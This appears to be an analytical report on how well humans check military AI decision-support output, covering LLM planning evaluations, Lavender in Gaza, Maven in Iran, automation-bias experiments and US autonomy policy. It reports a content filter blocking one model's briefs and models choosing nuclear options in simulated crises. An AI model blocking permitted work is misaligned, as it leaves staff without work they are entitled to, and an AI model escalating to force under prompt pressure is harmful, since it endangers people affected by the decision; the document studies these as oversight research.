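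The models did worst at looking ahead. Their briefs contained only 31% of the required points about what the commander would need to know, and 38% of those about when to decide and which places to watch. In the cargo-ship case, one such place is the headland that the ship should pass by midnight if it is going north. A plan that leaves out the headland can still be viable, since the patrol vessel has the fuel and crew to wait off the northern port, but the vessel will wait there all night while the ship unloads somewhere else.

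About 60% of the missed points were omissions, which a viability score is unlikely to reflect because it is based on what the plan contains. Each brief also made three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about one crisis, and four out of five about another.

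Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human briefs for comparison, because a planning team takes a week or more to write one, so these results don't show that language models are worse than a human staff. The word limit also forced the models to leave things out, and they scored higher without it. Giving a model more time to reason made no consistent difference, but stronger models usually beat weaker ones from the same maker, so later models may well do better.

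Human experts again had trouble agreeing. Four qualified planners marked the same 190 checklist items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The items were narrow, such as whether a brief made a particular point, and there is little reason to expect planners to agree more often on the broader question of whether a whole plan is viable.

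### Asking the same question twice

Two officers who ask a language model the same question may get different plans. One reason is that a model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Another is that the officers may word the question differently, with one asking how to "stop" the ship and the other how to "intercept" it.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured both effects in a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They asked five models to recommend a course of action in their own words, collected the answers in sets of 20, and used software to score how much each pair in a set differed in meaning. Scores run from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a check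 on ordinary answers, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37.

All five models gave recommendations that varied by more than synonyms and word order could explain, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common. The researchers then set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the answer more than randomness had. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but a navy could use the same method to test any tool it is considering buying.

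Newer models still answer inconsistently in simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave eight models each multiple-choice prompt five times. A model's five answers all matched for 43% of prompts overall, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 11% of prompts, the same model chose no escalation in at least one run and a nuclear option in another. These are strategic choices with no agreed right answer, and the wording can push a model towards force. In one scenario in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for instance, the model is told that defeat means the destruction of its political system and that "all options must be considered". Routing a patrol vessel is a much narrower problem, so a model's answers may well be more consistent.

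An officer who asks for three options wants them to differ, and COA-GPT's instructions required this. Variation becomes a problem when the officer asks for one recommendation and acts on it. If a tool recommends the northern port in 70% of runs and the eastern port in the other 30%, two officers who each ask once will get conflicting advice 42% of the time, and they won't know unless they compare answers.

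Staff can test a plan by asking the tool for it several times in different words before committing a patrol. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research in which inconsistent answers helped to reveal hallucinations, so disagreement between runs is a useful warning. Agreement is less informative because software that ignores the weather can make the same mistake in every run.

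## How much checking do operators do?

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how long operators spend checking what these tools propose. Israeli officers who spoke anonymously about the war in Gaza gave the only public figure from people who did the job, about 20 seconds per name. American officials have said a lot about how fast their tools produce results, but apparently nothing about how long anyone spends checking them.

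### Twenty seconds a name

The Israeli figure concerns Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said that the software marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. The army didn't require officers to find out why the software had picked someone, or to look at the raw intelligence behind the choice. According to Fortune (2024), the army had allowed such assassinations before the war only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

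In testimony that the Guardian published and Ednews reproduced, one officer said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage." He did dozens a day and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Before bombing a suspect's house, officers checked that the target was male, according to Common Dreams. That could stop a strike on a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not one on a male civilian. The officers also estimated the harm to bystanders, but they did so on the assumption that the target was the right person.

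The number of names doesn't fully explain the haste. At 20 seconds each, 60 names take 20 minutes, so the officer's "dozens" would have filled only a small part of a shift. Pressure from above may explain more. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said superiors were always demanding more targets. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in 37 days, which is a heavy load for an army at war but not an impossible one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that lists like Lavender's could be a useful starting point if the army employed enough analysts to investigate each name, and that the legal and ethical problem is what happens after the initial machine screening.

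About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources said, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. If the sample was 300 names, the number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. Sampling can estimate how many errors a list contains, but finding them all requires somebody to check each name, which the officers said took 20 seconds.

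The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its published reply to the Guardian, it describes the "system" as only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It adds that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. The reply doesn't include review times or the number of names analysts rejected.

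Both accounts may be partly right, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did in a particular period. Opinio Juris also found the accounts partly consistent. Four days after the investigation appeared, army spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about targets, according to UPI (2024). So Lavender's existence is no longer disputed, but its role and the quality of the checks still are. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, concluded that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. It also judged that the army had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

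Six first-hand accounts are fairly good evidence that some officers worked this fast in the first weeks, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the war and very little evidence about other armies.

### A thousand targets in a day

The pace of the American campaign in Iran is much better documented. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute, which takes the second figure from a Central Command fact sheet. That averages about 325 a day after the first day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, which is consistent with that average. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

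These figures don't show how long reviews take, because staff vet many targets before a war begins. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual practice, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Fixed sites such as bases come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

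Suppose that 900 of the first day's 1,000 targets came from the old list and had each received an hour of review, spread over several years, while the other 100 were found that day and got three minutes each. The average review time would be about 54 minutes, even though one target in ten got hardly any scrutiny. A staff that gave every target three minutes could have struck the same 1,000, so the daily total doesn't show how much review each target got.

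Strike counts from later in the war could be more informative, because planners use up their prepared targets and have to find new ones. But the public totals don't separate old targets from new or show how many came from software. As planning for Iran progressed, Maven proposed hundreds of targets, with coordinates and a ranking by importance, according to two unnamed sources in a Washington Post report summarised by the Turkish outlet Anews. We don't know how many of these targets were struck by US forces or rejected by a reviewer.

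A long review can also fail because the information being reviewed is out of date. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. The attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Albergotti's sources think the site was on the prepared list as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that analysts had missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images. If they are right, a reviewer could have spent an hour on the old file without finding the mistake, while a few minutes with a recent image or a business directory might have revealed it. Similarly, an analyst who spends an hour reading last month's file on the cargo ship from the earlier examples won't learn that it has since changed its name.

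Shanahan also suspects a human mistake at Minab, while officials cited in press reports blame over-reliance on AI, among other things. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the school as a target. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, found no official explanation as of 24 March. In late November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings of its investigation.

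Official statements about human review have been much more general. Admiral Cooper has promised that humans make the final decisions, but software could still do much of the checking. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. This might help a busy lawyer spot a problem, but a lawyer who relies on it alone hasn't checked the strike independently.

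### Twenty people instead of two thousand

CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American military history, and supporters often cite the comparison. CSET's researchers had unusually good access and watched one exercise, but much of their information came from people who had built or used the system.

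If both teams handled the same number of targets in the same time, the new one spent 1% as much staff time on each. Much of the saving probably came from cutting drudgery. Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, said his own people once spent only 3% of their time on analysis. If the same was true of the 2003 cell, its analysis took the equivalent of 60 full-time people. Even if software now did all the data gathering, a team of 20 would have only a third as much time for analysis. Cukor wasn't describing that cell, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that cutting drudgery can't explain the whole reduction, and that either the software now does some of the analysis or people do less of it.

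The comparison also gives little information about mistakes. The corps developed Maven through exercises that ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, where there were no civilians to hit by mistake. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. CSET doesn't report how long the 20 people spent reviewing each target, or how many they got wrong.

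The Army's hope of 1,000 decisions an hour would give a team of 20 an average of 72 seconds per target. That is a little less alarming than it sounds, because CSET's wording includes decisions to dismiss a target. If the team dismissed 800 candidates in 30 seconds each, it would have four minutes for each of the other 200. That still isn't long to decide whether to fire, and the team might have dismissed real threats among the 800.

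Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a Bloomberg interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning for about 1,000 targets in 2003 took 50 to 100 people six months. He said one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That would cut the time per target from about 52 hours, assuming 50 people working 40 hours a week, to about five minutes, assuming one person working 12 hours every day. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have reviewed the targets afterwards. But if his figures are roughly right, the planner could have done little more than read what the software had prepared.

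The table sorts the main evidence by who vouches for it.

| Evidence | Kind of source | What it shows about checking |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 seconds per name (Abraham) | Unnamed officers with first-hand experience | Time spent at one step, early in the Gaza war |
| Analysts must examine targets independently (IDF) | Official statement | The rule, but not whether analysts followed it |
| "Accept. Accept. Accept." (Kraus) | An officer quoted in a book | Rapid approval, with no times or error count |
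| Review 24 to 48 hours before a strike (Albergotti) | Former officials and unnamed sources | Usual practice, but not what happened in Iran |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days (The Washington Institute) | Official figure | Pace only |
| 20 people matching 2,000 (CSET) | Researchers' interviews and observation | Staff numbers only |
| 2,000 targets planned by one person in two weeks (Democracy Now!) | Named executive of the vendor | About five minutes each, by inference |

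The official figures are the most precise evidence but the least informative about how much operators check. The most relevant evidence depends on people whom outsiders can't question.

### Six thousand options in an hour

Checking plans differs from checking targets because the software can produce hundreds of plans for a single task. In the Air Force's DASH-2 test, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour. At one minute per option, one person would need more than 100 hours to review one vendor's set. A reviewer might be able to check in a minute whether a patrol vessel has enough fuel for the distance, but not whether it is chasing the right ship.

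In the later DASH-3 test, 97% of the best tool's options were viable. At that rate, about 180 of the 6,000 options would be unsound, compared with 1,800 at the 70% one vendor scored in DASH-2.

Supporters can fairly reply that no staff would read 6,000 plans. Henley reports that Colonel Ohlund, who led the tests, said the machines explore many courses of action but people carry out only some of them. If the staff examined only the top three of the roughly 300 options for each of the 20 problems, one person could read all 60 in an hour, at a minute each.

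This makes the work manageable, but the outcome then depends on the ranking. The DASH-2 tools ranked options by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the changing situation. An airman who took part told DefenseScoop that the software often explained its rankings, which made battle managers more confident in their choices. At 97% viability, about two of the 60 options would be unsound if the ranking were unrelated to soundness, and a careful staff might well find both.

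But some mistakes make a plan look better than it is. If the tool ranks interception plans by how soon the patrol arrives, a plan that omits a refuelling stop will show too early an arrival and rank near the top. With 180 unsound plans spread over 20 problems, each problem has nine, so unsound plans could easily take the top three places. Overall, 97% of the plans would still be viable, but a commander who saw only the top three would see no viable plan. A good ranking could instead put every unsound plan so low that nobody sees it. A navy buying such a tool should therefore ask what share of its top-ranked plans were viable. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published that figure.

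Staff who read only the top three plans also miss good ones that the software has ranked too low. They could check the ranking by reading a few of the other 297, chosen at random. Before relying on a tool, they could also check a random sample of 300 from the full 6,000, which would take five hours at a minute each. If about 3% of the sample were unsound, the overall rate would be between roughly 1% and 5%. As with Lavender, the staff would learn how often the tool goes wrong, but not whether a new plan is sound.

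### No common standard for verification

American commands don't all check AI output in the same way. This became public after CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's false claim about its cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, experts told CNN that tools, orders and safety standards vary across the government, and that the United States has no single standard for verifying the tools' output. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that there are no standardised joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets, and that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors.

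TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* also says that practices vary between military organisations, and that nobody has disclosed which checks the report on the ship went through before it reached the people preparing to board. These three articles all rely on CNN's reporting, so they count as one source. However, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had described a similar situation in July, after their own research. They found that many units were acquiring and trying out decision-support tools on their own, which helps innovation but makes coordination and control harder.

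Some variation is sensible, since a depot that uses a chatbot to count shells doesn't need the same checks as a team about to board a ship. Variation becomes a problem when one command relies on another's work. Suppose one headquarters requires analysts to open every source document, while another requires only a supervisor's signature. Both send reports marked "reviewed". The officer who receives them can't tell which one an analyst has checked against the evidence, particularly if a chatbot has put both into the standard format.

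Informal checking habits are harder to rely on when an AI service has many users. A small intelligence team can learn from experience whose summaries need a second look, but an officer can't judge a stranger's report that way. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its own AI service, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar. Most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with targets.

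### The figures that no military publishes

No armed force appears to publish its review times, its rejection rate or the number of errors its reviewers catch. All three are needed to judge how well operators check the tools' output.

Review times can reveal checks that were too short for the reviewer to open a source, but a reviewer who took longer may only have reread the summary. Rejection rates are just as ambiguous. A 1% rejection rate may mean that the tool is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its proposals. If 50 of 1,000 proposed interceptions are wrong and reviewers reject 50, they may have caught every error, or they may have rejected 50 good proposals and approved all the bad ones. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the number of errors reviewers caught with the number discovered later.

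Militaries can find the later errors only by investigating after the operation. Without an investigation, Larry Lewis told O'Connor, a military can't know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. Maven also analyses the results of strikes, according to Anews, but if the software has labelled a school as a barracks, it may then record the strike as having destroyed a barracks. An investigation would therefore need evidence from outside the platform, such as reports from people on the ground.

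Some of the missing figures may already exist. The Department of War says an Air Force research unit collected data on operators' performance and workload during DASH-2. Software that passes a target from one officer to the next could also easily record when each of them opened the file and when they approved it. Armed forces have a reason to keep wartime figures secret, because an enemy who knew that reviewers had two minutes per target might flood them with decoys. That reason is much weaker for an exercise that used invented targets and ended a year ago.

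## Does a human check catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors, but the number varies widely between experiments. Nobody appears to have published a test of how many mistakes officers catch when they review a language model's interception plans. The closest evidence comes from studies of military personnel who identified aircraft or judged mock strikes, and of doctors who reviewed a language model's medical advice.

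### Trusting too much or too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a tool's wrong advice. For example, an officer sends a patrol north because the tool shows a cargo ship heading north, even though a coastguard station has reported it heading east. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something, such as a second ship, because the tool didn't flag it.

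The opposite fault, **algorithm aversion**, is rejecting a tool's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

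Pressure doesn't always make people accept the tool's answer. Because checking takes time, a hurried officer may accept that answer or stick with a first impression. A heavy workload probably encourages omissions most, since an officer with forty alerts to clear has no time to look for problems the tool didn't flag.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people showed more automation bias with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research that found people distrust a tool more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally reliable.

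Fluent text can sound more certain than it should, which may lead people to trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Plausible text is also tiring to check. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated several language models' answers reported an "overwhelming cognitive load".

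The best-documented military failures of this kind involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the software classified it as an incoming missile. In April another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot in an F/A-18. These were two of only eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Tornado crew's attackers had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to trust the system but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry also blamed the software's broad criteria, missing communications equipment and a fault in the Tornado's identification system, so automation bias was at most part of the cause. *Probe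 Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had followed the rules. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that this was never included in operators' training. In the F/A-18 case, The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake.

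### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, and did this ten times. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

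People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, and the rate was three to four percentage points higher in harder rounds. Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more trusting. The estimated chance of switching answers on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on the advice, not mistakes.

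In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

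The cadets' result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that their training helped. They were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates how stubborn people were. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 519 rounds. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of these, so it seems to include some in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

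The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, even though the advice was no more likely to be right in those rounds. A vendor's claim about testing could similarly raise officers' trust without helping them spot a particular mistake.

An Australian experiment found that simulated AI advice, right or wrong, did not significantly change how often trainee officers made the correct decision about whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainees short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. Some films had labels that imitated an AI's, such as one marking what the stranger was carrying, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and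 the trainees could see the stranger for themselves. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The largest military experiment found algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting tool. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. Shereshevsky (2026), who helped to run the experiment, stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that a single study has clear limits. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines, but it measured willingness to approve strikes, so it doesn't show whether participants rejected the right ones.

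### Doctors who reviewed wrong advice

Doctors have done much worse than the cadets when the wrong advice concerned something difficult to judge. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Drops this large mean that the wrong suggestions misled the radiologists and didn't just fail to help them.

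Language models can mislead doctors too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Researchers planted serious errors in the advice for one group, whose diagnostic scores were significantly lower.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer and its sources, and answered again. This experiment is the closest match to an officer reading a chatbot's answer with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

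Chanda and colleagues also measured how well the physicians distinguished good advice from bad. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 65% of the time, so the human check failed in about a third of those cases.

An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found the second problem on a larger scale. GPT-4 did very well on its own, but access to it didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, so the doctors evidently left much of its ability unused.

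*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with a more reassuring result. Pathologists adopted an AI's wrong answer and did harm in only 0.2% of readings. But the 0.2% is a share of all readings, and the AI may have been right in most of them. If the AI was wrong in 1% of readings, for example, pathologists would have adopted one in five of its wrong answers.

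### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who forms a judgement before seeing the tool's answer catches 8 of the errors, so the navy acts on 2. If the reviewer sees the answer first, they catch 4 and the navy acts on 6, three times as many.

The better reviewer may also reject good advice. Suppose the reviewer who judges first rejects 9 of the 90 sound recommendations, while the other rejects none. The navy then loses nine good interceptions to avoid four bad ones. That is sensible if a bad interception means firing on an innocent crew, but perhaps not if it means a wasted trip. Judging first also takes longer. At ten minutes per recommendation instead of two, reviewing 100 would take nearly 17 hours instead of just over three.

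A commander might prefer to keep the faster method and add a second reviewer. If the second reviewer also catches 40% of errors, and is no more likely to miss the ones the first reviewer missed, they will catch 2.4 of the remaining 6 on average, leaving 3.6. But if both read the same summary, the remaining errors are probably ones that can't be seen in it, such as the ship's change of name, and the second reviewer may catch none of them. The three groups of Patriot operators all mistook the same F/A-18 for a missile, so they gave little more protection against that error than one group would have.

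Asking the same language model to check its own recommendation has a similar weakness, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. Checking with different models helps more. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't count false alarms, and the combined systems may have raised many.

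A second reviewer helps most when they have different evidence. If an aircraft crew reads the name on each ship's stern and catches only half of the six remaining errors, three are left. An officer with the same screen would leave 3.6, even on the optimistic assumption.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Judging before seeing the output* is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the invented example suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which some doctors consulted an AI first and others used it for a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all judged first, yet they still abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model's output contradicted it. The method at least leaves a record of each disagreement for someone else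 to review.

Showing sources helps reviewers catch errors only if they read the sources critically. Citations were useful evidence in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, where the model was right 93% of the time when most reviewers thought a citation supported its answer and 66% when they didn't. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers with plausible citations may have been more convincing even without them.

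Reviewers catch more errors when they can compare a text with the full original. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects results from studies of clinical review. In one, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, including omissions. In another, clinicians who had the source document found about half of the omissions. The studies differed in other ways, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

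A test of an AI reviewer shows more clearly why a checker needs the source material. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked short financial briefs for planted faults. It caught none when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one look-up in the company's accounts, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment did not test people, but a person who can't consult the source material faces the same difficulty.

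Explanations have mostly made people more willing to accept advice. In the Israeli experiment, participants stopped preferring human sources when they were given more detail about the software's reasons. The abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes this as more thoughtful evaluation. It may be, but explanations that lead people to approve more strikes help only if the extra strikes are sound. In a medical experiment that *AI Consilium* cites, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't fix this. Battle managers in the Air Force's tests grew more confident when the software explained its rankings, but that doesn't show that they caught more errors.

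*Showing uncertainty* has better support, at least in one form. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI each assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. In three of the cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of each answer, based on the average score from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher in diagnostic reasoning, though the true improvement could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

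The group received both aids together, so the trial can't show which one worked. I expect the case-by-case rating matters more, because a doctor can't tell from a general accuracy figure which answer is wrong.

The rating is also only as reliable as the models that produce it. If they rely on the same false report as the tool, an officer will see a favorable rating beside a wrong answer.

Planting test errors to keep reviewers alert is largely untested. Researchers planted errors in several of these experiments to measure detection, but they did not test whether regular planting improves it. *Counting the Bandages* hints that it might, since the AI reviewer checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common.

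A navy could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the AI tool's output. If they catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 40%. If they also catch 8 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which 12 got through. This estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Training has mixed results. The physicians misled by ChatGPT had all received 20 hours of training, and experience only partly protected the radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology trainees in which the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher level of training, but the researchers want larger studies to confirm this. Learning about AI in general may matter less than practicing the task, including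 spotting the tool's typical mistakes.

The Patriot crews lacked that kind of practice. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes a later demonstration in which expert operators coached crews through deliberate practice. The results were positive, and units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught. The Army also gave Patriot a setting that requires operators to consent before the system engages a target, but this doesn't make them better at recognising friendly aircraft.

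### How far the results apply to trained crews

Trained crews may do better than these experiments suggest, because they know their equipment, work in teams and can call someone who has seen the ship. They may also behave differently when lives are at stake. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where doctors received a chatbot's report before seeing a patient. Software couldn't reliably tell their notes from other doctors' notes. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but they didn't count how many of its errors the doctors caught.

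CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the system aboard the Vincennes, and concludes that an organisation's training, processes and policies affect how prone its operators are to automation bias. A result from one service may therefore not hold in another, even if both buy the same software.

The military experiments also tested easier checks than an interception plan needs. A cadet could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, but an officer can't tell from a map whether a ship has changed its name. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The cadets also gave their own answers before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who opens an alert from a planning tool sees the tool's answer first.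 For both reasons, the cadets' low error rate probably understates how often officers would make mistakes.

The experiments also contained far more errors than a good tool would make. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft task and in half the cases in the traffic-light trial. The Air Force's best planning tool produced viable plans 97% of the time, so a reviewer would see about one unsound plan in 33. If people do become less watchful as a tool becomes more accurate, a reviewer would be most likely to miss a bad plan after approving a long run of good ones.

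## Would testing, design and rules make the checks real?

Better testing, design and rules could catch many of these tools' errors. But the main US policy on autonomy covers weapons, and no published US rule requires an independent check of a decision-support tool's proposals.

### What the Pentagon's autonomy directive covers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

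The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that forecasts a cargo ship's destination and proposes a patrol doesn't fire anything, so it can fall outside the directive even if officers follow its advice every time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this gap matters because such tools now shape lethal decisions and can introduce errors into them.

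It isn't always clear whether targeting software counts as part of a weapon system. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise selected ones, and Maven does similar work. If the Pentagon connected such software directly to a launcher, there would be a good case for treating the two as one weapon system. The case would be much weaker if the software sent its recommendation to an officer who then telephoned the launcher's crew, although that officer might check the recommendation no more carefully than the operator of a connected system.

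CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would usefully require the armed services to test the software against adversaries who adapt, retest it after changes, and certify that its operators had been trained. However, as long as an officer selected the targets, the software would probably count as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from the senior review that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

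More fundamentally, the directive is meant mainly to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits people or things that commanders didn't intend to target. A decision-support tool can cause a different error by misleading commanders about what to target. For example, a tool might wrongly convince a commander that a ship is carrying weapons. If the commander then orders the navy to stop it, the patrol stops the ship the commander intended, so this isn't the kind of error the directive is designed to prevent.

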